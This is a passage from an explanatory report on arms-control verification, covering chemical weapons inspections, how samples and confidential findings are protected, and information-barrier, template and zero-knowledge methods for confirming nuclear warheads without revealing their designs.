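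Cooper argues that the inspectors' free choice of rooms "to all intents and purposes" ruled out chemical weapons in every zone of the British building. A 20% sample is too small to support that conclusion. If the inspectors had initially thought there was a 50% chance that the building contained one forbidden room, finding nothing forbidden in the eight rooms they inspected should lower their estimate only to about 44%. If they had given the same 50% chance to three forbidden rooms, it should fall to about 33%.

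The better argument for the offer is that it deters cheating. A guilty host that lets inspectors choose the rooms runs a one-in-five risk of exposure even if it has only one room to hide, and many governments would not take that risk. But a host that has already refused full access may have no safer option, so the inspectors should not treat the offer as proof of innocence.

The odds can also be worse than they look, because in the most sensitive British zones the hosts divided the space again and offered access to only a percentage of the smaller parts. If inspectors could see 20% at each stage, their chance of finding one small hidden item would be 20% of 20%, or 4%.

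The experts at the 2002 workshop considered a hypothetical case in which a host let inspectors into 5 randomly selected rooms out of 15 in a research laboratory. All five were empty. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it, but the host refused because it was not in the random selection. Some experts thought random selection was the wrong method in this case. Tucker explains that it works best when the spaces look the same from outside and serve the same purpose, as storage bunkers do.

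Several of them wanted the inspectors to walk through the whole building with the doors open before choosing five rooms to examine closely. This would help in the missile laboratory too. If a glance were enough to rule out 20 of the 40 rooms, examining 8 of the remaining 20 would double the chance of finding a single forbidden room, from 20% to 40%. The host would have to let inspectors glimpse every room, but it could cover the most sensitive equipment first.

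### What the practice inspections found

The British programme consisted of six practice inspections at government sites over two years. A defence minister told Parliament in November 1990 that it aimed to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its security interests, and to draw lessons for the Geneva negotiations (Hansard (1990)). Britain believed it was the first country to try this.

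Other governments then held practice inspections too. France inspected one of its own ammunition depots in June 1990 and concluded that it needed more trials, according to the chronology published with Cooper's article. In February 1991, Britain and Germany reported on two joint inspections, and that June Britain reported on practice inspections at civil chemical plants, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. In June 1992, Spain sent a report on its own trial to the Conference on Disarmament, where states were negotiating the Convention.

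The British work seems to have influenced the final rules directly. Cooper's 1990 list of ways to manage access includes random selection, covering equipment, removing papers, logging off computers and turning off data displays. Part X contains all five in very similar words.

The exercises also changed how hosts prepared. Cooper advises hosts to decide in advance the minimum they must hide at each site, start with a more restrictive offer, and allow more access when inspectors need it. Being helpful also protects secrets, because satisfied inspectors leave sooner. But a Foreign Office official who reviewed the British trials at the 2002 workshop warned that inspectors became suspicious when hosts seemed too helpful, because they felt they were being led. The official's main conclusion was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access.

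The exercises inside nuclear weapon sites support that conclusion. They offer much less evidence about whether inspectors would detect cheating, because the hosts' task was to demonstrate compliance without revealing secrets, and the hosts had helped design the exercises.

By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had also held trials, some with OPCW staff. The trial teams had only about ten inspectors, while the workshop's hypothetical inspection of a large chemical complex needed 30. Language was a problem in Brazil, where some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about three quarters of what they heard. Tucker also reports that American military sites gave some of the worst opening briefings because they tried to reveal as little as possible.

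The OPCW still trains for challenge inspections, although its *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2024) reports that it held no exercises for them in the year to May 2024. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised in Slovakia with real chemical warfare agents, surveying a site, taking samples and documenting who handled them. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) describes the training as covering complex scenarios for challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use.

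According to the same update, missing paperwork could seriously slow an inspection. In May 2025, 51 of the Convention's 193 members had not designated a point of entry, 20 had not supplied usable visa information, and 107 had not specified which radio frequencies inspectors could use. These gaps could give a guilty host more time to remove evidence. The host's duty to record departing vehicles begins 12 hours after the team arrives, so a visa problem that delays the team once the host knows the location also delays the start of that record.

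## How are samples, records and findings kept confidential?

Covers and locked doors protect secrets only at the site. Inspectors have to take some information away with them, in samples, notes and a report to headquarters. The OPCW and the IAEA protect this information partly by limiting what their analysts can learn and partly by forbidding staff to disclose what they learn.

### Chemical samples

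OPCW inspectors mostly analyse samples by gas chromatography-mass spectrometry. The instrument vaporises the sample and sends it through a long, thin tube, from which different chemicals emerge at different times. It then breaks up the molecules of each chemical and weighs the fragments. Analysts can look up the pattern of weights in a library. According to the OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis*, the method usually works at concentrations down to about one part per million.

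An instrument this sensitive also detects the leftover ingredients, solvents and by-products that could reveal a company's process. A company can therefore insist on a "restricted" mode, a form of blinded analysis. Inspectors then compare the sample only with the OPCW's own database of about 5,000 chemicals relevant to the Convention. They are not allowed to use the general libraries that would identify ordinary industrial chemicals.

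For a sample from a pesticide plant, the two modes might give these results:

| Chemical in the sample | Full analysis | Restricted analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The pesticide | Identified | No match |
| A by-product that points to a secret catalyst | Identified | No match |
| A nerve agent ingredient in the database | Identified | Identified |
| A new nerve agent that is not in the database | Unfamiliar compound that analysts could investigate | No match |

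The last row describes the main weakness of restricted analysis in both routine and challenge inspections. Member states added the Novichok nerve agents to the Convention's schedules only in 2019, the year after an attacker used one in England, so a search limited to listed chemicals would probably have missed them before then. The database can also lack a scheduled chemical, because the schedules cover whole families of compounds.

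Restricted analysis can hurt an honest company too. Impurities sometimes produce a false match with a banned chemical, and the mistake is harder to explain when analysts cannot identify what else is in the sample. The company may then have to reveal more of its process to clear itself. When the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack, it drops the restriction and looks for any chemical, listed or not.

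The host keeps part of each sample, as under the American model agreement, so it can run its own test if it disputes the result. Under the OPCW's procedure, each sample is divided into eight portions, and five are set aside in case inspectors need outside laboratories.

Sending samples abroad is more sensitive, because another laboratory could run a full analysis. The general inspection rules in the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* call for analysis on site where possible. If samples leave the site, at least two approved laboratories must test them and return whatever they do not use. By their first review conference in 2003, the Convention's members had still not agreed on procedures to keep such samples confidential, "despite intense negotiation", the OPCW reported. The UK government tells companies that samples will go to the OPCW's laboratories only as a last resort.

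### Nuclear swipes

The IAEA's cotton swipes pick up dust that may have lain in a building for years, and the agency can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material on them. A trillionth of a gram of uranium contains about 2.5 billion atoms. In reactor fuel enriched to 4%, about 100 million of those are uranium-235, more than enough for a laboratory to measure the enrichment.

Laboratories can measure particles one at a time, which matters because an average can hide the evidence. If a swipe picks up 999 uranium particles enriched to 4% and one of the same size enriched to 90%, the average is (999 × 4 + 90)/1,000, or about 4.1%, which looks like ordinary fuel. The 90% particle, measured separately, would suggest that somebody had handled bomb-grade uranium. According to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards*, a 1995 study for the US Congress, swipes of dust from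 Iraqi equipment played a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories.

Swipes can also expose legitimate secrets, such as the range of enrichments a plant has produced and whether it has used uranium recycled from spent fuel. To protect these secrets, the IAEA hides where the sample came from. It cannot easily limit the analysis to an agreed list instead, because it is looking for undeclared activities.

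Every swipe goes first to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria, where staff screen it and replace its identity with a code. They send some samples on to a network of 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries. The partners do not learn which country or site a sample came from. The IAEA also includes control samples whose contents it already knows, to catch laboratory errors.

Coding samples makes it harder for a laboratory to leak a country's secrets or skew a result to help an ally or hurt a rival. But only a few plants in the world handle certain kinds of material, so an expert might still guess the source from the measurements alone. The IAEA must also keep the key that links codes to places, or it could not use the results.

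Larger uranium and plutonium samples from declared sites similarly arrive at the agency's laboratory without information about their geographical origin, and laboratories in member states double-check duplicates, The Fiji Times reports. A government that doubts the IAEA's chemists therefore has a second set of measurements to consider.

### From the notebook to the report

At a chemical plant, the company must identify which information is secret. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook* warns American companies that officials will not otherwise treat it as confidential business information. If a company forgets to mention a sensitive flow diagram, it could end up in the inspectors' notes.

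In Britain, the inspectors lock and seal their workroom whenever they leave it, which protects the company's papers and their own equipment. Before leaving the site, they show a draft of their findings to the company and government officials, who can ask them to correct errors or remove sensitive business information. The company also agrees the report's classification. Officials then check that the inspectors' computer drives have been wiped and that they are taking no documents without the company's full consent. Wiping the drives matters even after a restricted analysis, because the instrument may have recorded more than the analysts were allowed to look up.

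The inspectors have ten days to prepare the final report, which may contain only facts relevant to the Convention. The inspected state can attach comments, and dissenting inspectors can attach their own observations. The report remains confidential, but the Director-General must tell the Executive Council about any uncertainties in it that cannot be resolved with the state. Otherwise, other governments learn little about an individual plant beyond what its own government has declared.

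### The duty to keep quiet

The Convention's Confidentiality Annex requires the OPCW to ask for only the minimum information it needs and to share it internally only with staff who need to know. Where possible, staff must store information in a form that does not directly identify the plant it concerns. The OPCW must also give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see that state's confidential information.

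The OPCW classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. The level depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much advantage it could give someone else, including a commercial firm (OPCW, 2008).

Inspectors may not disclose confidential information even after they leave the OPCW. The Annex sets no time limit on this duty, although the personal secrecy agreements it requires need to run for only five years after the job ends. The Director-General must investigate a suspected breach, can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. But the OPCW is not liable for what its staff leak, so a company that loses a valuable recipe cannot expect compensation from it. A Confidentiality Commission considers disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW.

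The IAEA's treaties are less detailed. Paragraph 5 of INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may give specific information about a state only to its Board and to staff who need it for safeguards work. It needs a Board decision and the agreement of the states concerned to publish even summary figures on a state's nuclear material. Article 15 of the Additional Protocol also requires a "stringent regime" for handling secrets, employing staff and dealing with breaches. The Board must approve this regime and review it periodically.

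### Can a host reject an inspector?

A host that does not trust a particular inspector can usually keep that person out. The OPCW sends each member state the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors, and the state has 30 days to refuse any of them. The state can also object to an inspector later, and that objection takes effect after 30 days. It does not have to give a reason. But once the state has been told of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone from the team for that inspection.

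The state must also accept each IAEA inspector. Under a safeguards agreement, the state replies to a proposed name within 30 days. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that doesn't reply within three months is treated as having accepted the inspector, which makes it harder to block someone by doing nothing.

The right to refuse an inspector is useful if, for example, the inspector used to work for a competitor or the host suspects a link to a foreign intelligence service. The OPCW takes a similar precaution in challenge inspections. Its fact sheet *Three Types of Inspections* explains that nationals of the accusing and accused states cannot join the team.

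But a state with something to hide can use the same right to exclude the inspectors most likely to find it, as critics accused Iran of doing in 2023. The harm can depend on who is rejected as well as how many. The OPCW could easily staff an inspection without ten of its inspectors, unless those ten were its best nerve agent chemists. If refusals hamper the work, the head of either agency can take the matter to its governing body, which puts political pressure on the state but does not overturn the rejections.

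### What has leaked

The best-documented breach followed an alleged chlorine attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. The OPCW's final report, in March 2019, found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used. Two months later, an unofficial study by an OPCW inspector appeared on a website. It argued that two gas cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack.

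Outside investigators interviewed 29 people for the OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020). They found that the inspector who wrote the study had given university professors a USB drive that supposedly held only public material but contained Highly Protected files. A second inspector had continued to discuss Highly Protected information with OPCW staff after leaving the organisation. Both refused to cooperate, and the investigators did not have enough evidence to show that either had sent the study to the website. The OPCW introduced compulsory confidentiality training and required staff to declare each year that they understood their duties.

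The second inspector, Brendan Whelan, disputes this account. Whelan (2026) argues that the OPCW's final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths, and that its leaders refused to discuss the omission. The OPCW replies that Whelan left before most of the analysis and had not seen the evidence gathered afterwards. In 2023 another OPCW team blamed the attack on a Syrian air force helicopter.

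Whelan also challenged the OPCW's sanction at the International Labour Organization's tribunal and won. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal's ruling proves them* (2026), the judges awarded 20,000 euros because the OPCW had not followed due process, but they did not rule on what had happened in Douma. The case suggests that secrecy can damage trust even in a correct finding, because outsiders cannot check the evidence and staff who disagree have no lawful way to publish their reasons.

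Governments can also misuse confidential results. In April 2018, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, read aloud from a confidential laboratory report on the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal. Lavrov said the laboratory had found traces of BZ, an incapacitating drug, and suggested that BZ, rather than a Novichok agent, had poisoned Skripal. The OPCW then had to explain that the BZ came from a control sample it had included to test the laboratory. Al-Bab reports that the day before Lavrov's statement, four Russian intelligence agents were caught trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a car park next door.

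None of these leaks exposed an industrial recipe. That is mildly reassuring for companies, but a company might never discover that an inspector had passed its secrets to a competitor.

### Is it better not to collect the secret?

A rule against disclosure works only if everyone with access obeys it. Suppose 50 people can read a file and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any year. If these risks are independent, the chance that the file stays secret for ten years is 0.999^500, or about 61%. Limiting access to 10 people raises that chance to about 90%. If inspectors never record the secret, nobody can leak it from their files, and the host does not have to trust their successors or their computer security.

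If inspectors avoid collecting secret data, they cannot go back to it later. If the OPCW learned next year about a new nerve agent, it could search old full analyses for traces of it, but it would have nothing to search if the analyses had been restricted. Avoiding collection therefore works best when inspectors know in advance exactly what they are looking for.

The Confidentiality Annex allows sensitive photographs and plans to stay locked up at the plant, like the documents in the American model agreement's sealed container. A break-in at the OPCW's headquarters would not expose these records, but inspectors would need the host to let them back into the plant to see them.

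## How does an information barrier confirm a warhead without showing the measurement?

To confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, inspectors have to measure the radiation coming out of it, which also reveals secret information about the weapon's design. The gamma rays show which isotopes are inside and in what proportions, and a full measurement gives clues to the mass and shape of the material. Kütt and Glaser (2019) warn in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that someone could use such data to reverse-engineer the weapon.

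An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes the full measurement but shows inspectors only an agreed result, usually a green or red light. Governments have studied the idea since about 1990 but have not yet used it under a treaty. American and Russian agreements mostly dealt with missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than warheads. The last of these agreements, New START, left out warheads in storage and expired in February 2026. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) notes that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of warheads under an agreement with another state.

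### Choosing what to test

In attribute verification, inspectors check whether an item has a few agreed properties. The United States, Russia and the IAEA chose three for plutonium items during the Trilateral Initiative, their joint project of 1996 to 2002 on monitoring material from weapons programmes. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, give them as follows:

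- The item contains plutonium.
- It has less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which distinguishes weapons-grade plutonium from the kind in used power-reactor fuel.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The exact ratio and mass may be secret, but "more than 2 kg" fits many possible objects. The threshold has to stay fixed. If inspectors could reset it after each measurement, every light would halve the range of possible masses, and ten lights would narrow a mass between 0 and 8 kg to within about 8 grams (8,000/2¹⁰).

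American engineers demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999 and a second, which measured six attributes, the following summer. Both developed intermittent faults that appeared only during secret measurements, when the barrier hid the information the engineers needed to diagnose them. Langner and colleagues suggested sending error codes to the host alone, over a one-way link that would prevent the host from interfering with the machine.

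Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that Russia and the United States had almost settled on a model verification agreement by late 2001. The Bush and Putin governments were less interested than their predecessors, and the project closed in 2002. Its final report found no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. This was optimistic, since nobody had yet built the instrument the three parties had specified.

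### One measurement, step by step

The Russian nuclear laboratory VNIIEF, in the city of Sarov, finished that instrument in 2009 with American funding. Its name, AVNG, refers to attribute verification with neutrons and gamma rays. The main parts in the original design were:

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gamma-ray detector | Measures the energies of gamma rays, which identify the isotopes |
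| Neutron counter | Counts neutrons that arrive close together, which helps to determine the plutonium mass |
| Shielding | Stops electromagnetic signals from getting in or out |
| Computers | Calculate the ratio and mass, holding secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off |
| Threshold comparison | Turns each result into a yes or no |
| Data barrier | Lets the answers out to the lights and nothing back in |
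| Security watchdog | Cuts the power if someone opens the system during a secret measurement |

*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three days of tests in June 2009. The instrument had an open mode, which displayed all the data on a monitor, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. It would run in open mode only if it detected grooves in the side of the canister, which marked the contents as unclassified.

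At the start of a day, the operators measured a container of known radioactive sources to check the detectors, then an empty one to record the background radiation. On the third day, they used open mode to measure a canister holding 1 kg of plutonium with an isotopic ratio of 0.25. Then they filled in the groove so that the instrument would treat the same canister as secret. They removed the monitor, closed the doors, armed the intrusion alarms and measured it again. The detectors collected the same kind of data, but only the lights showed the result.

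The correct lights for the three plutonium sources that the operators measured were:

| Test source | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

Kondratov and colleagues report that every measurement gave the right pattern, including one of a decoy that emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The operators also opened the electronics room during a secure measurement, pressed the emergency stop and cut the power, and the system shut down as designed.

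The operators also had a fourth source, with 2 kg of plutonium and a ratio of 0.10, but Kondratov and colleagues do not list a measurement of it. An item exactly on a threshold should pass only about half the time, because small measurement errors decide the result. The two sides therefore need to set thresholds well away from the values of real items, or honest hosts will sometimes get a red light.

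Testing a whole store of plutonium would take much longer. The Trilateral working group assumed that a state secretly taking back about 1% of the monitored material could matter strategically, and based its sample sizes on this figure. If 10 of 1,000 containers were false, inspectors would have to test about 260 at random for a 95% chance of picking at least one false container. Kütt and Glaser say attribute measurements can take several hours. At four hours each, 260 measurements would take 43 days of continuous work.

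### Two kinds of trust

In the early 2000s, Russian visitors to the United States saw a green light that supposedly confirmed weapon components were real. One said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery, Glaser recalls in Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019). The Americans owned the components, had built the machine and controlled the room, so they could have made the light turn green whenever they liked.

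An information barrier has to satisfy both sides. The host makes sure that the machine is safe to use near weapons and will not leak secrets (certification), and inspectors make sure that the lights reflect a real measurement of the item (authentication).

Authenticating the machine for the inspectors or certifying it for the host would be fairly easy alone, but doing both is harder. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) explains that each side wants to be the last to handle the machine before it is used. With that last access, the inspectors could add a hidden transmitter, or the host could add a switch that turns the light green. Certification also gives the host a good opportunity to tamper, since it may involve taking the machine apart with no inspector present. After a secret measurement, the host also has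 reason to keep the machine, in case some of the data is still inside.

### Building a machine both sides can trust

One remedy is to test the machine on unclassified sources whose contents inspectors already know. This helps only if the machine works the same way on secret items. At Sarov, one computer handled the measurement and another controlled the security mode, and no information could pass from the second to the first. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the measurement computer therefore received no signal indicating whether an item was secret. A dishonest programmer might still be able to make the software behave differently when it detects some feature of the radiation itself, and tests on a few known sources could miss this.

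Another problem at Sarov was that the American observers were not in the room during the measurements. They followed by telephone from a conference room and watched a video each afternoon. To show that the video was genuine, the operators waved at the camera on request and displayed objects the Americans had handed over that morning, such as an airline baggage tag. The observers also chose one of the sources to be measured. These checks were good evidence that the video showed that day's work, but they could not show what was happening inside the electronics.

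Random selection lets inspectors take apart a copy of the measuring machine without opening the one that has taken a secret measurement. The host certifies several identical copies, and the inspectors randomly pick one to use and at least one to take home. If there are two copies and the host has tampered with one, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will use that copy and dismantle the clean one. If there are ten copies and the inspectors dismantle all nine that they do not use, the host's chance of getting one tampered copy past them falls to 10%. These figures assume that the inspectors would recognise tampering.

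The copies must also stay identical after the choice. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool* that this is hard to guarantee when the working machine sits in the host's building, far from the border. The two sides can put joint seals on the equipment and share custody of it, but then they have to trust the seals. Building the machine from modules makes it easier to carry samples home, though very small modules are harder to keep track of.

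The host can use the same method if the inspectors supply the machines. Kowitt and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the host checks the machines by destroying all but two of *n* copies. If the inspectors have tampered with two, the chance that both survive is 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 2% for ten copies. But if one leaking copy is enough to reveal the secret, the inspectors need to tamper with only one, and the chance that it survives is 2/*n*, or 20% for ten copies.

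Joint design gives both sides a better idea of what to look for. The American observers recognised all the main parts at Sarov because they had spent years discussing the design with the Russians. Luke (2010) concludes in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that adversaries can design an instrument together, but that this project took much too long. Staff turnover caused delays even though the experts met twice a year in its early stages and held monthly calls.

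### Simpler electronics

A machine with fewer parts would be easier for both sides to check. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped the whole circuit from photographs. The chip's makers are also very unlikely to have hidden a flaw to defeat warhead inspections, because nobody had designed such inspections yet. Inspectors would still need to confirm that the host had not swapped in a modern imitation.

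Kowitt and colleagues went further in 2026 and removed all digital electronics. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or cut open. A beam of neutrons passes through the item to a detector. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, and faster neutrons reach the detector sooner, so the arrival times show which isotopes are present. Only 15 of the circuit's parts handle the raw signal. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive in agreed time windows and blocks all other signals before anything can record them.

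In a test, the team compared highly enriched uranium with depleted uranium, which contains very little uranium-235. They divided the count in a window where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons by the count in one where it does not. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of about six standard errors. Because inspectors see the counts rather than just an indicator light, the team disguised the counts by putting a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam.

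This seems an improvement on a cabinet of computers, but it is not yet a trusted inspection system. The team has not tested it with plutonium or with realistic weapon shapes. Inspectors would also have to authenticate the detector, power supply and neutron generator, since tampering with any of them could falsify the count before the signal reached the simple circuit.

### The UK-Norway exercises

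Britain and Norway began working together in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify dismantlement. In their main exercise, in Norway in June 2009, they swapped roles. Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state of "Torland" and Britons played inspectors from "Luvania". The "weapon" contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so nobody risked revealing a real design.

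The two countries had jointly designed an information barrier, and each had built one. The device showed a green light if it detected the declared material, then deleted its data. The inspectors used it four times as the hosts dismantled the weapon, and it detected the cobalt each time. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) report that both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations.

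The exercise also exposed practical problems. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal vehicles properly. The hosts needed some covered tools for dismantlement, so the inspectors could not seal them, even though a cover could have hidden a container for stolen material. At times inspectors outnumbered their escorts, and some could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts supplied the equipment used inside the facility, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. The green lights therefore showed that the procedure could work between cooperative partners, but not that it could detect cheating.

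The next exercise, at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment in December 2010, went less smoothly. This time the British hosts had instructions to put security first and wait for requests from the Norwegian inspectors. They withheld building plans and would not discuss how the weapon container was made, so the inspectors could not identify routes for removing material secretly or judge whether the host could fool the radiation detector. The inspectors left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process. Inspectors still need to know a good deal about the room and the container to interpret the information barrier's light.

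Norway and the United Kingdom adapted their information barrier to test the isotopic ratio of plutonium, tried it on real samples at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and checked a more accurate version against standard samples in 2014. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which was easier to authenticate. But their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still calls the barrier a research tool. Adding functions had made it more complex, and Glaser has cited it as a design that lost its simplicity.

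Sweden and the United States later joined Britain and Norway in the Quad partnership, which held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at a British air base in 2017. A wider partnership of more than 25 states is now developing verification methods. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that no project had yet produced a machine that a host would allow near secret items and inspectors would trust.

### Could something else pass the test?

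A green light does not prove that an item is a warhead, even if the equipment works correctly and no one has tampered with it. A lump of weapons-grade plutonium above the minimum mass would pass all three Trilateral tests. A state could hand over such lumps for dismantlement and hide its real warheads. Norway and the United Kingdom did not solve the problem of establishing what an item is in the first place, which they call the "initialisation problem".

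The Trilateral Initiative avoided the problem by setting a more modest goal. Its members considered verifying that items were warheads or warhead components, but decided to accept secret items without proof that they were either. The aim was to put plutonium under permanent IAEA monitoring, so a lump of weapons-grade plutonium would serve nearly as well as a weapon component, because the host would still be giving up the material.

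These tests work well for a treaty that limits plutonium, although inspectors could credit the host with only the minimum mass in each container. At Sarov, for example, a canister with 2.1 kg would have produced the same three green lights as the one with 3.5 kg. The tests are poorly suited to a treaty that limits warheads, because a state with spare plutonium could pass them without dismantling any warheads.

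Inspectors could reduce the risk of being shown a fake by starting when the host removes the warhead from its missile and following it under seal to the dismantlement building. A state is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on for deterrence. The host can also provide records of a weapon's history, but Norway and the United Kingdom found that these have limited value unless measurements or other evidence support them.

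Adding more attributes would make a fake harder to build. But each new test requires the machine to process more secret data and gives both sides more equipment to check. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that attribute measurements could show only that an item was consistent with a nuclear weapon. To identify a particular type of warhead, inspectors would have to compare the item with a trusted example, a method called template comparison.

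## How can two warheads be shown to match without recording their design?

In a template comparison, inspectors check whether other items give the same radiation measurement as a trusted warhead, called the reference item. The template is a protected measurement of the reference item. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) argues that templates are harder to cheat than attribute tests. Once the two sides have fixed the thresholds for an attribute test, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass.

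A good template comparison would catch a host that had removed part of the plutonium but left enough to pass the threshold. The two sides also do not need to agree on which properties make something a warhead.

Matching warheads against a template requires someone to keep the secret template safe and unchanged for years. Inspectors also need to know that the reference item was a real warhead.

### Storing the template

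Staff at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States takes warheads apart, have used templates since 1994 to confirm which plutonium core is in a sealed container. They already work with the secrets, so the equipment does not have to hide anything from them, but foreign inspectors would need a machine that keeps the design hidden.

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, built a template-matching machine called the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS). Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) explain in *Trusted Radiation Identification System* that it sorts gamma rays into 17 broad energy groups, so a template is little more than 17 numbers and their uncertainties. To test another item, the machine calculates how many standard errors it differs from the template in each group, then averages the squares of those differences. The item passes if the average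 is below 4, meaning the typical difference is less than two standard errors. Inspectors see only whether the item passed.

The host keeps the template because it is secret, so inspectors need assurance that the host has not replaced it. When TRIS makes a template, the host and the inspectors each supply a random number. The machine combines the two numbers into a secret key, digitally signs the template with it, and loses the key when the power goes off. At later inspections, the machine checks the signature before using the template. The host knows only one of the two numbers, so it cannot sign a substitute. But the inspectors have to trust the machine that does the signing, a familiar problem with electronic barriers.

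Sandia was still working on this in 2024. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that puts the secret and open electronics in separate sealed cases and turns the circuit boards so inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

A simpler option is to store the template on paper. In *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) punched theirs into a card as a pattern of holes. The host keeps the card. When the inspection machine reads it, it displays a cryptographic commitment, a short digital fingerprint that binds the host to the data without revealing them. Inspectors write down the fingerprint on the day the reference item passes and check it at every later inspection. If the host has changed even one hole, the fingerprint will be different.

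Inspectors cannot work backwards from the fingerprint to the template. They could still test plausible templates to see whether any gave the same fingerprint, so the host adds 208 arbitrary binary digits to the card, which creates far too many possibilities to test. The host can also lay a mask over the card to reveal only selected holes, for instance to show that the count in one energy group is below a limit.

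Glaser and colleagues tried the method on measurements of a real 4.5 kg ball of plutonium. Each measurement takes two to three minutes, and all 100 repeats matched the template comfortably. This suggests that a genuine item would seldom fail, but it does not show how well the method catches fakes.

### Finding a genuine warhead

If the template were made from a fake warhead, identical fakes would pass inspection. The usual proposal is to take the reference warhead from a missile on active duty, where a fake is least likely. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, suggest that inspectors arrive unannounced at a randomly chosen launch site and pick a warhead at random from one of its missiles.

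Suppose a state put identical dummies on one in ten of its missiles. Inspectors who picked a single missile would have a 10% chance of taking a dummy as their reference. If they picked three and compared the warheads with one another, they would be fooled only if all three were dummies, which has a 0.1% chance (0.1³). They would also have a 27% chance of picking a mixture of dummies and real warheads, which would expose the dummies.

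Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes how inspectors could extend this by comparing a large set of supposed warheads, including some they had chosen from deployed missiles. At least some of the deployed warheads must be real, so if all the items in the set are identical, they are all real.

The argument depends entirely on the deployed warheads being genuine. A panel from Sandia and Los Alamos that reviewed the Princeton work in September 2014 pointed out that identical objects could all be equivalent to an empty container. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, conclude that comparison moves the problem of authentication elsewhere. Vavrek and colleagues also leave that problem open, because a full solution would require secret knowledge of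 how a country moves and guards its warheads.

This limitation seems serious but not fatal, because inspectors would have to solve the problem only once for each type of warhead and could then use the answer for all others of that type.

### Proving a match without measuring the secret

The machine behind an electronic barrier measures secret information, which the barrier then has to protect. In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed in *Nature* a measurement that would never contain that information. They borrowed from cryptography the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

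Their 2012 paper illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice has two small bags containing the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and pours the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs, counts the marbles and confirms that the two buckets in each pair hold the same number. Alice then empties one bag into each of the two remaining buckets, and Bob counts the totals.

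If the totals are equal, the bags almost certainly were too. Alice could have cheated by making one pair of buckets uneven, but there was only a one-in-ten chance that Bob would leave her that pair. Bob still does not know how many marbles were in the bags, because he does not know how many the last two buckets already held.

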